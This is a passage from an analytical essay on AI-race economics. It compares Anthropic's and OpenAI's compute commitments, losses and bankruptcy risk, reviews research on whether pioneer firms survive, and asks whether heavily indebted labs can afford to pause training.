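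More violent attacks would spread the damage further. A missile strike could start a war that harmed the leader's whole country. The most extreme option on Delaney's list, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, could wreck electronics across the continental United States, harming the labs in second and third place as well as the leader.

A conflict over chips might begin in Taiwan rather than in the leader's country. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would increase the risk of war there. A war that stopped production would hurt every developer that depended on those chips, including any in the country that started the war.

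## Whether the fastest spender is the likeliest to go bankrupt

Ordering a data center can bankrupt a lab, even if no rival ever attacks the site. Labs reserve computing power a year or two before they use it, so they have to guess how much their customers will be spending by then. If they guess too high, they still have to pay for what they reserved.

In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how buying too much computing power could bankrupt Anthropic. The company's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But if Anthropic ordered $1 trillion of computing power a year and its revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could prevent bankruptcy. Fivefold growth, or tenfold growth that came a year late, would be just as ruinous.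 *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports this as his reason for spending carefully.

### Two labs and one wrong forecast

Amodei also gave Patel a simplified example of a lab's finances. The lab spends $100 billion a year on computing power, half to serve customers and half to train new models. Customers pay it $150 billion, so it makes a profit of $50 billion before salaries and other costs.

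The same proportions show what a wrong forecast costs. Suppose two labs each earn $15 billion a year. The bold one orders enough computing power for tenfold growth, and the cautious one orders enough for fivefold growth. Each lab's revenue then grows sixfold, to $90 billion.

| | Bold lab | Cautious lab |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue it planned for | $150 billion | $75 billion |
| Computing power it ordered | $100 billion | $50 billion |
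| Actual revenue | $90 billion | $90 billion |
| Computing power its customers use | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Computing power left for research | $70 billion | $20 billion |
| Profit before other costs | −$10 billion | $40 billion |

The bold lab loses money even though its revenue has grown sixfold, because it needs growth of about 6.7 times to break even. The cautious lab needs only 3.3 times. But if growth had been tenfold, serving all the cautious lab's customers would have taken all its computing power, so it would have had to turn some of them away or stop training new models.

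The bold lab also has three and a half times as much computing power for research, so the fastest spender may well advance the fastest too. If the extra research produces a better model and revenue reaches $150 billion a year later, the lab will make $50 billion a year and easily recover its loss. It goes bankrupt only if nobody will lend or invest the $10 billion it needs in the meantime. Amodei thinks the benefit of extra research is limited because each additional dollar improves a model less than the one before.

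### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic published its finances in October 2026 in the prospectus for its share sale, and amended the prospectus on November 2. By then it had signed commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In *Anthropic’s S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) counted $630 billion in the October version's main contracts, and Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that amount.

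Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, roughly 2% of the $475 billion that Anthropic had committed to cloud computing alone. The company acknowledges in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects growth to slow. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, notes that it also depends heavily on a few large customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft.

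Anthropic's growth has already slowed. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then rose 47% in the third, to $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Four quarters of 47% growth would multiply revenue by about 4.7, close to the fivefold growth that Amodei said would bankrupt a lab that had planned for tenfold. But he also said in February that Anthropic had not bought enough computing power for tenfold growth, so it has some room for error.

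The $895 billion would be spent over several years, so it isn't comparable to the $1 trillion in Amodei's warning, which was a single year's bill. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that some of the capacity will only start between 2028 and 2031, and that other deals last up to 20 years.

How soon Anthropic could run out of money depends heavily on when its payments fall due. At its third-quarter rate, the company's revenue is about $68 billion a year. If the $895 billion fell due evenly over ten years and revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would be short by about $22 billion a year before salaries and other costs. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale, which raised another $81 billion, so it could cover that gap for about nine years. If the payments fell due over five years, the gap would be $111 billion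 a year and the money would last less than two years.

### The leader is losing less than its rival

Anthropic's current finances are strong for a company growing this fast. Tully calculates that the company took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It earned just over $2 in the second quarter for every dollar it spent on computing power, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. Its official loss for the first half was about $80 billion, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge for notes that investors can convert into shares.

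The figures in Anthropic's prospectus imply that it lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter, measured by operating income (revenue minus the costs of running the business). It then made $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. By this measure, the prospectus doesn't support Karpf's claim in September that Anthropic had managed two profitable quarters in a row.

The third-quarter loss is also poor evidence that Anthropic ordered too much. Rijo quotes two main reasons for it. One was a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which the company would have made about $1.4 billion. The other was $5 billion of computing power that Anthropic rented on short-term contracts, at a much higher price than under its long-term ones. A lab that needs extra capacity at short notice has probably ordered too little in advance. Ordering too little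 can therefore be expensive too, although a lab can stop renting computers more easily than it can get out of a 20-year contract.

OpenAI is losing far more.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Recent quarterly operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Cash flow | About +$3.5 billion in the first half of 2026 | About −$45 billion expected in 2026 |
| Computing power and infrastructure | $895 billion committed | $856 billion planned |

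The quarterly figures come from Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts this year's cash burn roughly 80% above an earlier projection and gives a forecast of another $40 billion for 2027. The $30 billion that OpenAI was reportedly seeking from investors would last about eight months at this year's rate.

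OpenAI was already losing money in 2025. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts that year's loss at about $21 billion. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) puts it at $38.5 billion, based on audited accounts. The smaller figure is spending of $34 billion minus revenue of $13 billion, so the larger one presumably includes other charges.

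OpenAI's spending plans have also grown quickly. In February it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing power, and by July the figure was $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Over the same period, OpenAI lowered its forecast of the total cash it would use to $278 billion, so it evidently expected revenue to rise by more than its costs. If that revenue comes late, OpenAI will need investors to cover a larger gap. However, its $856 billion may be less binding than Anthropic's $895 billion, because a plan is easier to cut than a signed contract.

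This comparison supports the idea that heavy spending is financially dangerous, but the second-place lab is in more danger than the leader. Google, in third, can pay for its AI from its other businesses.

### Character.AI and the fate of pioneers

No leading lab has gone bankrupt, so there is no direct evidence about how often it happens. AI companies that aren't near the frontier can also fail. Character.AI, a chatbot company once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It offered AI companions and was not competing to build the most capable models. Futurism reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company had also faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. According to the company, a buyer won its platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, and the service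 will keep running if a court approves the sale.

In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) traced the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Almost half of the pioneers, the first firms to sell in each category, eventually failed. Earlier studies had found that pioneers did much better, but those studies left out firms that had failed and often relied on managers' accounts of who had been first. Firms that led the market early in its growth entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers and were much more successful.

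The comparison with early leaders is somewhat unfair to pioneers, because a firm counts as an early leader only after it has won many customers. The results also depend on how researchers define a category, since a narrower definition can turn a follower into a pioneer. In 2002, Robinson and Min compared 167 pioneers in industrial goods with 267 early followers and found that the pioneers were more likely to survive. In 2006, Min, Kalwani and Robinson found that pioneers had the advantage when a product improved on an existing one, but were often the first to fail when it was really new.

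AI models are arguably closer to the second case, which favors the claim that going first is dangerous. But these studies are about who enters a market first, and the first entrant may not lead later. ChatGPT created the mass market for chatbots in 2022, so OpenAI is more like a pioneer than Anthropic is. A failed product also doesn't necessarily bankrupt its maker. Johnson & Johnson sold Chux disposable diapers long before Pampers existed and easily survived losing that market.

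### Whether a lab with large bills can afford to pause

Financial pressure could make a lab less safe if it can't afford to stop. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026), Amodei has admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.

A short pause in training might cost surprisingly little. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing power for research and only $2.4 billion on serving customers. If it had stopped training, it would still have owed the money for that computing power, but it could have sold some of the capacity to customers. By the third quarter it was renting extra computers at high prices, so a pause might even have saved it money for a while.

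A longer pause is harder to afford. Patel suggested to Amodei that a lab that stopped training would be profitable for two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. If every lab paused together, this problem would mostly disappear, but the labs would still have to pay the bills for the growth they had expected. If a joint pause kept revenue at $90 billion in the earlier example, the cautious lab would still make $40 billion a year and could wait as long as necessary. The bold lab would lose $10 billion a year until its contracts ended. The fastest spender therefore has the strongest financial reason to oppose or break a pause.

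There isn't yet much evidence that labs behave this way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down by itself, but the company announced its training delay a month later. OpenAI also postponed a large training run after the Hugging Face attack, despite its losses. But neither company has stopped long enough to endanger its payments.

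A lab can also lose customers by being cautious. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's risk factors include the end of humanity* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was still fighting a related national security designation in court and warned investors that other customers might delay purchases or stay away. The dispute has not been ruinous, since Anthropic's revenue still grew more than twelvefold in the year to September.

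An accident could do more financial damage than a pause. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also warns that a serious incident at any frontier lab could bring a public backlash and strict new rules for all labs, Ortutay reports. If customers left every lab for a year, the labs with the largest fixed costs would run out of money first, even if the accident had happened at another lab.
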